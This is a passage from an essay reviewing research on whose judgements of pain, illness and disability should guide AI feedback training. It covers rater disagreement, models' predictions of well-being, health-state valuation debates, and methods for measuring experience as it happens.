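A larger study, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), did find that members of the group a post was about rated it differently from outsiders. It collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts concerning eight groups. Three raters from the group and three from outside it judged whether each post would be toxic to that group. The outsiders therefore had to predict other people's reactions, much as healthy people predict life with an illness.

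The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often missed harm to Asian people, but more often overstated harm to Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two errors were about equally common. No single correction would suit every rating, as with agony and disability.

Saying that outsiders "overstate" harm assumes that insiders' ratings are correct. Suvarna and colleagues make this assumption, which is reasonable when the question is whether a post would hurt those same insiders. But 27.5% is probably too high as a measure of the gap, because two three-person panels from the same group would also disagree fairly often.

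Suvarna and colleagues also placed many of the posts within an invented conversation, which should have reduced disagreement if outsiders had only lacked context. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups, so a fuller description doesn't necessarily close a gap between people who know a situation from the inside and people who don't.

In this study, Suvarna and colleagues also trained two models on insiders' ratings. Existing tools for detecting toxic posts matched those ratings only 63.6% of the time on average. The new models did better, beating OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. A model can evidently learn some of what insiders see. But the new models differed from the existing tools in other ways besides whose ratings they learned from, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using insiders' ratings.

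### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Companies could hire experts instead of people with first-hand experience. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to judge 360 chatbot responses to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including empathy, correctness and the severity of any harm it might do.

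The raters agreed very little. Their agreement was measured on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values close to 0 mean that scores barely depended on which response was being rated. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. They disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about responses to people with ADHD, where less was at stake.

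Much of the disagreement was systematic. One criterion was whether the chatbot made its limitations clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for this because they didn't state outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought suggesting professional help was enough. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those same responses a 2. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the user would seek help, and one stressed the user's culture and circumstances.

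Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. But the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

Jafari and colleagues didn't compare the psychiatrists with people who had been suicidal, so their results aren't evidence of an experience gap. The results do suggest that such a gap would be hard to find in ordinary ratings of chatbot answers. Two raters can agree about how terrible suicidal despair is and still score an answer differently because they disagree about disclaimers. Researchers would need to ask raters about the despair separately from the answer.

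### Raters who contradict themselves

Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

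The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, so these contradictions are unlikely to cancel out as random ones mostly would. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so inconsistent raters are not necessarily wrong about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

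Checking for consistency also wouldn't reveal an experience gap. A comfortable rater can undervalue agony by the same amount every time, while someone who rates severe pain as much worse after having a kidney stone would look unreliable. A company that removed inconsistent raters could therefore lose people whose judgement had changed because they had learned something.

### A model that predicts people's choices

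Trained models can be tested directly by comparing their judgements with people's. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. The researchers asked 2,907 Americans to read pairs of invented life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covered a person's work, family, friendships and death in three to five paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same choices.

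Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 and a person agreed about two-thirds of the time, with a correlation of 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

One reason is that people are less consistent than the model. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they changed their minds about a quarter of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that people chose as if at random about 30% of the time, compared with 6–9% for the model. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the life most people really preferred in 86–92% of pairs.

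Predicting people's choices is easier than estimating how much they value each part of a life. Abdel Haq and colleagues compared how much weight people and the model gave to a longer life relative to income. When the model answered immediately, it gave longevity about 45% more weight than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better but gave longevity about 127% more weight than people did, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

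A deeper problem with taking human choices as the standard is that the respondents had not lived either life, so they chose by imagining both. If people imagine some kinds of life wrongly, a model can match their choices only by making the same mistake. Suppose one story included years on dialysis, which Riis and colleagues found to be much less miserable than healthy people expect. A model that perfectly predicted healthy people's choices would have to overestimate the misery of dialysis, and the high correlation would be a sign of that error.

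Abdel Haq and colleagues say that nobody can yet be certain whether language models recover people's preferences or copy biases that look like preferences. They suggest testing models where researchers already understand the human bias. Dialysis would be a good place to start. Researchers could ask a model how people feel after a year of treatment and see whether its answer is closer to what patients report or to what healthy people predict.

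A model that follows the majority will also tend to leave out people who have had unusual experiences. After removing the effects of random choice, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that, on average, a fifth of people preferred the life the majority rejected. If people who have lived through agony are mostly in such minorities, a model could predict the public's choices very well and still almost never choose as those people would. Telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, family circumstances and attitudes didn't meaningfully improve its predictions.

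The experiment provides little evidence about extreme outcomes. Ages at death ranged only from 60 to 90, and none of the five details the researchers analysed concerned severe pain. The only health detail was that the person had been well before their final illness, and it affected people's choices too little for a useful comparison with the model.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, comes closer to testing a model against people with experience of illness. The study used answers from people with a history of cancer to create 50 synthetic patients, who chose between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, correctly predicted about 70% of the other 20. Given only five, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The lower score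 doesn't show that GPT-4 started with a healthy person's view of cancer, because patients also differ from one another. But a model that needs examples of each patient's choices is a poor substitute for asking patients.

### What models expect poor health to do to a life

Another test compares a model's predictions with how people say their own lives are going. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their survey answers about health, income, work and other matters. The models overestimated how much poor health lowered life satisfaction, the same error that healthy people make about many lasting illnesses.

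The cause is less clear. The models also exaggerated the effect of unemployment, and three of the four exaggerated the benefit of education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models rely on public writing, which describes education as a route to success and unemployment as a disaster.

To test how much wording matters, researchers gave four models invented research linking one absurd experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, to high life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to low satisfaction. They then asked the models to predict satisfaction for experiences whose descriptions fell between the two. In three of the four models, predictions changed gradually with the wording, although the invented research had not mentioned those experiences. If the same is true of illness, models' predictions about a condition may depend heavily on the language people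 use to describe it, and healthy people probably write many of those descriptions.

The models' errors were largest for people with very low life satisfaction. This could happen without any problem specific to misery, because any method that keeps its predictions near the average will be most wrong about people at the ends of the scale. Ordinary statistical models had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The errors are still a bad sign for extreme outcomes, since a model could overestimate the harm of ordinary poor health and also underestimate how unhappy the unhappiest people are.

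These results come from smaller, older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer ones may do better. The survey asked people to rate their health in general, so it can't show how models judge a particular disability or a life of severe pain. Response shift could also explain part of the difference, if people in poor health had lowered their standard for a satisfying life.

### How models judge disability

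Several studies have looked at what models write about disability, which is only indirect evidence of how bad they would rate it. *AccessEval* (2025) compared answers to similar questions with and without a mention of disability. When a question mentioned a hearing impairment, the answers were over 67% more negative in tone. Some of this may be appropriate, since questions about deafness often involve a practical difficulty. But answer quality also fell, by more than 42% when the question mentioned a mobility impairment, partly because the answers relied on outdated assumptions and didn't suggest suitable adjustments.

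Models can also idealise disability. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), researchers had models write social media posts in the voice of disabled people. The posts emphasised strength, resilience and campaigning for rights, but their emotional tone was more negative than in posts written in the voice of non-disabled people. Admiration and pity can both come from the focusing illusion, because both involve seeing the disability as the most important thing about the person's life.

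Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared models with disabled people directly. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four models to rate the toxicity of 200 online comments, most of them prejudiced against disabled people. For the prejudiced comments, the average ratings out of 10 were:

| Rater | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 |
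| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 |

GPT-4, Claude and Gemini gave significantly lower ratings than disabled people did, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of non-disabled people. The gap with disabled people was widest for comments that sounded kind. Disabled people gave an average rating of 9.67 to a comment telling someone that autism was a gift that made them smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

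The evidence that models reproduce the outsider's view is mixed. When Phutane and colleagues asked disabled people and AI models how prejudiced the same comments were, Claude gave higher ratings than the disabled people did, and GPT-4 and Llama gave similar ones. Only the people received definitions of toxicity and prejudice, so the instructions may explain some of the differences.

AI models did better in a more recent comparison. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people and GPT-4o to point out prejudiced language in short stories, explain the problem and suggest better wording. Other disabled people then compared the two sets of comments. They agreed with both equally and preferred GPT-4o's, mainly for their clear and consistent style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human comments.

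The instructions may have put the human writers at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues asked them to sound objective, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal examples, where first-hand experience would show most. The study does show that a model can explain prejudice in a way many disabled people accept. But both studies are about language, and a model that recognised every insult to disabled people could still badly misjudge what their lives are like.

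### Equal treatment of pain and accurate judgement of pain

Most research on how models handle pain is about whether they treat patients equally. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests whether models from six families treat pain differently depending on a patient's race or sex. This matters because doctors in the United States undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. Tests with an earlier dataset, Q-Pain, showed such differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but evidence on newer models is mixed.

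A model could pass a test that varies the patient's race and still undertreat everyone. If it behaved as though every patient's agony were 40% as bad as it is, the test would not detect the error. Testing accuracy would require an outside standard, such as the trade-offs people make while in severe pain.

The paper points out that models sometimes change their answers when given the same prompt again, so researchers running such a test would have to measure this instability before treating a difference as bias. If a model rated lifelong nerve pain as 300 times as bad as relief from a back operation is good, then gave a figure of 1,000 on the next run, comparing either figure with a patient's would mean little.

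### The links that remain untested

Three of these studies test whether a rater's experience affects the rating. *Activating the Annotator*, *ModelCitizens* and Phutane and colleagues all compare people who have relevant experience with people who don't, but the raters judge offensive language rather than how bad a state is to live in. The psychiatrist study and Ghafouri and colleagues test whether ratings are stable enough, and raters agree enough, for the ratings to be used in training, regardless of the raters' experience.

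Evidence on how ratings affect a trained model comes from the toxicity models in *ModelCitizens* and the earlier experiments on sycophancy and gender stereotypes. The other studies examine finished models. Abdel Haq and colleagues compare one with the choices of people imagining a life, and Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues with choices based on real patients' answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues use people's reports about their own lives, so their study comes closest to testing whether models exaggerate the harm of illness. None of these three studies can trace a model's errors to the people who rated its answers, because models also learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing.

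None of these studies tests whether people who have been in agony rate AI answers about agony differently from people who haven't, or whether such a difference carries over into trained models. To test both, researchers could ask people with and without cluster headaches to compare the same pairs of answers about risky treatments, train a separate reward model on each group's choices, and use each to train a copy of the same language model. If the two copies gave different advice, the experience gap would have affected what the model tells users, but the researchers would still have to decide which copy gave the better advice.

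## Whose judgement should count when experience changes the answer

If models trained on people with and without cluster headaches gave different advice, a company would have to pick one to release. Health services have faced nearly the same choice for decades, between the values of people who have lived in a health state and those of people who haven't.

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, found 82 papers that argued for asking either patients or the public. They sorted the arguments into 16 reasons for asking patients and 19 for asking the public. Several reasons appear on both lists. Supporters of each group say the other group misjudges adaptation and pays attention to the wrong things. Both also say that their own choice is better for patients. Both can be right, because giving a condition a low value makes curing it look more worthwhile, while giving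 it a high value does the same for treatment that keeps patients alive with it.

Helgesson and colleagues clarify part of the dispute by separating the question of how bad a state is from the question of who should decide what to do about it. A group can have the right to decide and still misjudge how bad the state is.

### People who have lived in the state

The main argument for asking patients is that they know what the state is like. John Stuart Mill gave an early version of this argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to rank pleasures. He argued that if nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures strongly prefers one, that one is more desirable, and that people who know only one can't judge. He applied the same test to pain, saying that the only way to learn which of two pains is more acute is "the general suffrage of those who are familiar with both".

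Mill's test is stricter than asking patients, because it requires experience of both conditions. Someone who lost the use of their legs at 30 meets that requirement, but someone born with the disability does not, and neither does a healthy person. Mill also wanted judges who could still appreciate both pleasures, and doubted that such people ever "knowingly and calmly" chose the lower one. That condition is hard to meet when judging agony, because people in severe pain know what it is like but are not calm, and those who have recovered may no longer know.

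Economists who favour patients' values also argue from welfare economics, which treats a society's welfare as the sum of how well its members' lives go, and each person as the authority on their own life. Treatment changes patients' lives, so patients' values should count. Those who favour the public's values reply that anyone may need the health service one day, so a sample of the public can fairly stand in for future patients. This reply fails because some people are more likely than others to need particular kinds of care.

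Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are the more accurate source, mainly because they are better informed, though they don't consider the question settled. They disclose that one of them had earlier published a value set based on people's own health.

### Citizens who pay, and patients who have lowered their hopes

The public pays for health care through taxes or insurance, and many economists infer that its values should guide the spending. Others compare a health service to an insurance policy, which people choose before they know what will happen to them. In a more philosophical version, people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be, so they cannot favour their own illness. An American expert panel used this argument to support public values in its 1996 recommendations.

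Paying for something may give people a right to decide, but they don't learn what dialysis is like by paying for it. The veil of ignorance doesn't clearly favour the public either. It hides which person you will be, but it need not hide what each person's life is like. Someone choosing from behind it would want the most accurate account of those lives available. At least one paper in the review uses the veil to argue for patients' values.

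Another worry is that patients have an interest in making their condition sound terrible so that the health service will fund its treatment. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients usually rate their states higher than the public does, which makes treatments that improve health look less valuable. This answer is good for most illnesses but weaker for the states that some cancer patients rate lower than the public does.

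The argument from payment is weak for AI because taxpayers don't fund most chatbots and users bear the consequences of bad medical advice. The comparison with insurance fits better because a company trains one model for millions of people before anyone knows which of them will develop nerve pain.

Supporters of public values also argue that patients' judgements may be inaccurate. Patients may report a good life because they have stopped hoping for a better one. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff and colleagues illustrate this with a "happy slave", who prefers slavery to freedom even though slavery harms their real interests. Likewise, a patient who no longer misses going out alone has still lost the ability to do so.

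Whether this shows that patients are mistaken depends on what a health state is. If it consists only of what being in it is like, there is no outside standard by which a patient's rating could be wrong. If it also includes what a person is able to do, outsiders may notice losses that the patient doesn't. That is a good reason to consult someone besides patients, but a poor reason to ask healthy people how many years of life they would give up, since their answers may reflect what they fear more than what patients can no longer do.

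A related argument is about fairness. Some patients work hard to adapt, and if their high ratings make treatment look less valuable, they may lose out to patients who made no such effort. This could justify giving the patients who adapted priority for treatment, but it doesn't make their ratings inaccurate.

### Informing the public first

A compromise is to leave the judgement to the public but tell them beforehand what patients report. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, asked 30 British adults in six Sheffield discussion groups what they thought of the options. The participants first imagined ten years in each of two health states and predicted how each state would affect things such as their enjoyment, relationships and independence. The researchers then showed them that, compared with patients, the public tends to overestimate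 the effects of physical problems and underestimate the effects of mental ones.

The participants generally thought patients' answers were more accurate. They didn't think that paying for health care as taxpayers made them good judges of illness, and they were surprised that the health service relies on people imagining it. One compared this to asking passers-by how a Porsche drives when its owner is standing there. They also saw problems with patients' answers, such as a personal interest in treatment or, in psychosis, a distorted view of their own condition, and some still wanted the public to have a say.

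The way the researchers presented the results may have encouraged this view, because saying that the public "overestimates" something relative to patients suggests that the patients are right. The participants were also predicting effects that patients can report directly. They might have been less willing to defer to patients on how many years of life those effects are worth.

One participant suggested giving the public half the weight and splitting the rest equally between patients and carers. Suppose the public and carers value an agony at −40 and patients value it at −100. The weighted average is −55, a value that no group holds. Averaging is a reasonable way to share power between groups that disagree about what matters, but if patients are right about how bad the agony is, the average still has three-quarters of the public's error.

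Most participants liked the idea of informing the public, as long as nobody tried to influence them. They wanted facts about how patients spend their days, and distrusted emotional appeals. One gave the example of a patient who just "sits there and goes it's awful, my life's awful". Some people thought patients were more accurate but were unwilling to change their own answers to match, which Powell and colleagues noted as a contradiction.

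The line between informing and influencing makes sense for disability. People in wheelchairs often work, travel and enjoy themselves, and a healthy person can learn this fact without being moved by it. But if someone has cluster headaches, "it's awful" may be the most important thing they can report. A rater who accepts only unemotional facts would learn how long the attacks last and how often they come, but little about how bad they are.

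### Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2026

Sweden is the usual example of a country that relies on patients to value health, and the United Kingdom of one that relies on the public, though the contrast is now less sharp. Under the older Swedish rules, quoted by Helgesson and colleagues, values from people with the condition took priority over average values from people imagining it. New guidelines from TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the Swedish state subsidises, have applied since 1 October 2026. TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026) still requires companies to start by asking patients with the condition about their quality of life. Companies may ask patients to value their health directly, for example with a time trade-off, or have them fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, in which case the companies must say how they turned the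 answers into values.

The passage doesn't repeat the old preference for patients' own valuations. In its form for applicants, *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*, TLV asks companies to describe and justify their valuation system but doesn't prescribe one. It seems a company could therefore have Swedish patients describe their health and then apply values from the general public. But practice may not have changed much. In its 2025 consultation on the new rules, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel*, TLV described its criteria for economic evaluations as ones it already used.

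In the United Kingdom, patients also describe their own health, but the public's judgements determine the value given to each health state. NICE requires valuation studies to reflect the general population, and it replaced the older value set partly because the population had changed since the 1990s. That reason makes sense if the aim is to represent citizens rather than to find out how bad a health state is.

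### Disability, torture and agony

Disability is the best case for trusting experience, provided that people adapt in the right way. Helgesson and colleagues list several forms of adaptation, mostly from an earlier analysis by the philosopher Paul Menzel and others. A cyclist who can no longer walk may take up wheelchair sport, become more skilled at using the abilities they still have, or find new goals. But patients may also deny how ill they are, forget what full health allowed them to do, or resign themselves to less. New skills and activities really make life better, so a high rating is accurate when it comes from them but not when it comes from denial.

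Resignation is harder to classify. Papers on both sides of the dispute cite stoicism, in which people come to want only what they can have, as support for their own view. The dialysis patients described earlier are some evidence against lowered hopes as a general explanation, because they thought good health would have made them much happier than healthy people actually were.

Hardly any of this applies to torture. A prisoner can't take up a new activity or practise getting around the problem, and an interrogator can switch methods as soon as the prisoner begins to cope. The harm often continues after the torture ends. When Steel and colleagues (2009) pooled surveys of people who had lived through war or displacement, torture was the factor most strongly associated with post-traumatic stress disorder. Some survivors go on to live good lives, but their recovery doesn't show that the torture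 was less bad than people think.

The "happy slave" objection is that people may rate their own situation too highly, so it gives no reason to discount survivors who say torture is worse than outsiders imagine. Their memories could still be wrong, and trauma might lead some of them to exaggerate.

People in agony may accept almost anything that ends it because they alone understand how bad it is, because they can think of nothing else, or both. A prisoner who gives up a friend's name under torture knows how bad the pain is better than any observer does. But the friend's life is worth as much as it was the day before, and someone who can think only about pain is badly placed to weigh it. We should trust the prisoner's judgement about the pain and be much more cautious about the decision to give up the friend to end it. Women who change their minds about anaesthesia during labour are in a less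 extreme version of this position.

If comfortable people underrate pain and people in pain neglect everything else, their answers may still set lower and upper limits on how much weight pain should get. Suppose a burns patient would have given up a year of later life to escape an hour of the pain, but after recovering would give up only a week. The right answer is probably between a week and a year. That range is wide, but it can be enough to make a decision. If a treatment isn't worth the risk of such pain even when an hour of it counts as only a week of lost life, a more exact figure isn't needed. The lower limit is unreliable if survivors remember the pain as worse than it was, as some women do after labour.

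### When experience changes the judge

Mill assumed that people can try both things and then compare them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences make this impossible. A person who has one learns something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also comes to care about different things. One of Paul's examples is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love their new lives and would never go back. But they now have the tastes of vampires, so you can't tell from their enthusiasm whether you should want to become one.

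Paul's examples of real transformative experiences include having a child. If becoming disabled is another, neither the person before nor the person afterwards is a neutral judge, because the first doesn't know what the disability is like and the second may have different values. Under standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the best expected value. Paul argues that they can't rationally assign a value to an outcome if they don't know what it will be like or who they will be when it happens.

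The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about how good or bad an outcome is, just as they can be uncertain about whether it will happen. In the case of the back operation, suppose a rater can't imagine the nerve pain but, after reading what patients say, thinks it equally likely to be 300 times or 1,000 times as bad as the relief is good. The average is 650, and with a risk of one in 500, exercise is the better choice if the average is above about 500. The rater should therefore recommend exercise, even without knowing what the pain is like.

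This is a convincing reply to the part of Paul's argument about ignorance, as long as patients' reports give some idea of the range. It doesn't settle which values to use if the experience changes them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Someone still has to choose the weights. If a person loves music before going deaf and no longer misses it ten years later, whether deafness counts as a serious loss could depend on those weights.

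People who are in agony, dread it or have recovered from it nearly all agree that it is terrible, and disagree mainly about how terrible. Changing values therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle to judging disability than to judging extreme pain, where the main problem is ignorance.

### Preferences as evidence

Some AI researchers think the dispute gives preferences too much importance. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, so developers should aim for standards that suit the system's role, such as being a good assistant, rather than try to satisfy preferences. They also argue that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

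They point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than saying what they want for themselves, and their choices are evidence about how to apply those standards. If so, giving more weight to better-informed raters doesn't override anyone's wishes. A rater who underestimates nerve pain is mistaken about which answer is harmful, much like a rater who misreads a drug's dose.

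Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might choose raters from the people a harm affects most, either because their interests deserve priority or because they tend to know more about it. When raters disagree sharply, a developer might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That could correct the ratings of agony if the strongest objection came from someone who had experienced it. But it would make the ratings of disability worse, because the strongest objection might come from a healthy person who finds the idea of using a wheelchair unbearable.

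They also support informed preferences, but only as a partial solution. Information helps when people's preferences change because they have learned something, but not when their values change or they have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their new preferences aren't better informed than the old ones. Acting on whatever a user wants now is also risky, since an AI system could then succeed by changing what the user wants.

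On their account, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two very different options is better, and helps the user make an informed choice. If a user asked about the back operation, it would give the odds, pass on what people with the nerve pain report, and leave the decision to the user. This avoids putting a single number on agony. But an assistant must still decide how prominently to mention a risk of one in 500, and an AI agent acting for a user may not be able to ask about every risk.

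The experience gap also partly affects negotiated standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that real negotiation won't always be possible, and suggest relying in such cases on what people would agree to. For a rule about severe pain, somebody who is probably comfortable would then have to predict what a person in agony would accept.

### Correcting the ratings, and who might abuse it

A developer who thinks that raters underestimate agony could adjust the ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises several doubts about such corrections but doesn't resolve them. A correction assumes that bias hides people's "true" values, which may not exist. It might also remove something valuable, and a company could use it to discard feedback it finds inconvenient.

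Whose judgement should count seems to depend on the case. When healthy people predict the mood of dialysis patients, researchers can replace the prediction with a measurement without losing anything of value. But if they used future mood to correct the choice of the pianist who would give up five years of life to keep the use of both hands, they would disregard what the pianist cares about. An adjustment for agony falls in between, because there is good evidence that comfortable people underrate some pains, but no measurement can establish how much a given pain should count against everything else.

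Raters may also have no original preference to restore. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should consider how AI systems change people's preferences and whether people would endorse those changes on reflection. The same question applies to showing raters a patient's account of agony. The account will probably change their answers, and a developer would have to explain why the new answers are better than the old ones.

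Developers could abuse such corrections. A drug company training a medical chatbot could dismiss raters' fear of a side effect as a focusing illusion and give it less weight. A government that wanted chatbots to tolerate harsh interrogation could exclude torture survivors as too traumatised to judge. Both would be citing real psychological effects. Publishing the original ratings next to the corrected ones, with the reason for each correction, would make such abuse harder to hide.

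A developer could also leave the ratings unchanged and give some raters more weight. Conitzer and colleagues note that this breaks the usual democratic rule that every vote counts equally, but they leave open whether that rule should apply to AI feedback. One reason to consider unequal weights is that an outnumbered group may otherwise be tempted to exaggerate. In their example, a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. This rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving it 0 instead. Using the median (the middle rating) removes this incentive, because the median is 6 either way.

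The median would be a bad way to combine ratings of agony. Suppose raters could put a number on it, and 5% said −100 while 95% said −40. The average would be −43, and the 5% would each have to say −1,240 to move it to −100. The median would be −40 whatever they said, so a company that used it would prevent exaggeration but also ignore the only raters who might know what agony is like.

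## Measuring value while people live through a state

Even raters who have been in agony may misremember it. Researchers can avoid that problem by asking people how they feel while they are in the state. Psychologists have developed several methods for this, mostly to study ordinary days. Swedish health economists have asked people to value their own current health, which measures something different from how they feel. None of these studies involved AI feedback, but a company could borrow their methods to improve ratings of extreme outcomes.

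### Beeps and diaries

Simply asking people how much they enjoy something can be misleading. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) suggests that some parents asked how much they enjoy looking after their children will say how much they think they should enjoy it, or worry about seeming like bad parents. Judgements of life as a whole are also easy to sway. People report being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer first asks about the weather.

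The dialysis study avoided these problems with experience sampling, in which people rate how they feel whenever a device beeps. Because the beeps come at random moments, an activity that fills a tenth of the day gets about a tenth of the beeps, so the average rating is close to the average feeling over the day.

The day reconstruction method interrupts people less than experience sampling does. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the drive to work, note how long each one lasted, and rate how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness and frustration during it. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) reports a trial with 909 employed women, whose answers closely matched established results from experience sampling.

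Both methods are weak at measuring severe pain. Someone having a cluster headache will probably ignore a beep, so the worst moments are the most likely to be missing. The person could describe the attack the next day instead, but by then they would be comfortable and might underrate it.

### From moments to a total

The simplest way to combine the ratings is to multiply each episode's average rating by its length and add up the results:

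total = t₁ × v₁ + t₂ × v₂ + t₃ × v₃ + …

Here t is an episode's length and v is its average rating. Three hours rated +1 and half an hour rated −2 give a total of 3 − 1 = 2. Krueger and colleagues point out that this measure works even if people spend their time badly, whereas a measure based on choices has to assume that people choose what is good for them.

The formula also assumes that an activity stops affecting how people feel once it ends. Krueger and colleagues mention exercise as a possible exception, since it may improve someone's mood for the rest of the day. Torture would be a much bigger exception, and researchers would have to keep collecting ratings for years afterwards to count all of the harm.

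Adding up ratings also treats an hour at −2 as exactly as bad as two hours at −1, and nobody knows whether people use the numbers that way. Krueger and colleagues designed the U-index (for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") to avoid this assumption. Participants rate several good and bad feelings in each episode, for example from 0 to 6. If the highest rating for a bad feeling is above the highest rating for a good one, the episode counts as unpleasant. Then

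U-index = time in unpleasant episodes / total time

Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours and spends one of them in a traffic jam, rating their frustration 4, their friendliness 3 and their happiness 2. If nothing else that day is unpleasant, their U-index is 1/16, or about 6%. It doesn't matter if another person only uses ratings from 2 to 4, as long as they use the numbers in the same way for good and bad feelings. Researchers average individual U-indexes to get a figure for a group.

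However, the U-index ignores intensity. Krueger and colleagues compare it to a poverty rate, which doesn't show how poor the poor are. An hour of cluster headache would give the same 6% as the traffic jam. Krueger and colleagues also cite research on people with paraplegia, who were in fairly good spirits most of the time only a month after their accident. This is evidence that good moods return quickly, but it doesn't show how bad the rest of the time is. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) told their critics that the index was never meant to cover every aspect of well-being.

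### A longer procedure that patients remember as better

Collecting ratings during an experience matters because people can later remember the worse of two experiences as the better one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an early experiment by Kahneman and others in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this and kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. Most then chose to repeat the longer version, although it involved more pain in total.

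The usual explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule). The colonoscopy patients described earlier also fit this rule, since their later ratings hardly depended on how long the procedure lasted.

To see how the rule can change a ranking, suppose a hospital has two ways of changing a burns patient's dressings, and the patient rates the pain every minute from 0 to 10. The short way takes ten minutes, all at 8. The long way has the same ten minutes, followed by five at 4 while the nurse finishes more gently. After either one the patient feels fine. (The numbers are invented.)

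| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings over time | 80 | 100 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Average during the procedure | 8 | 6.7 |
| Average over the same 15 minutes | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| U-index over the same 15 minutes | 67% | 100% |

If the patient's memory follows the peak-end rule exactly, they will remember the short way as an 8 and the long way as a 6, and will ask for the long way next time, even though the sum of the ratings shows that it involves more pain. Averaging the ratings may not correct this error, because the five milder minutes also lower the long way's average. The average ranks the two correctly only if it covers the same 15 minutes for both, which for the short way includes five minutes when the patient is already comfortable.

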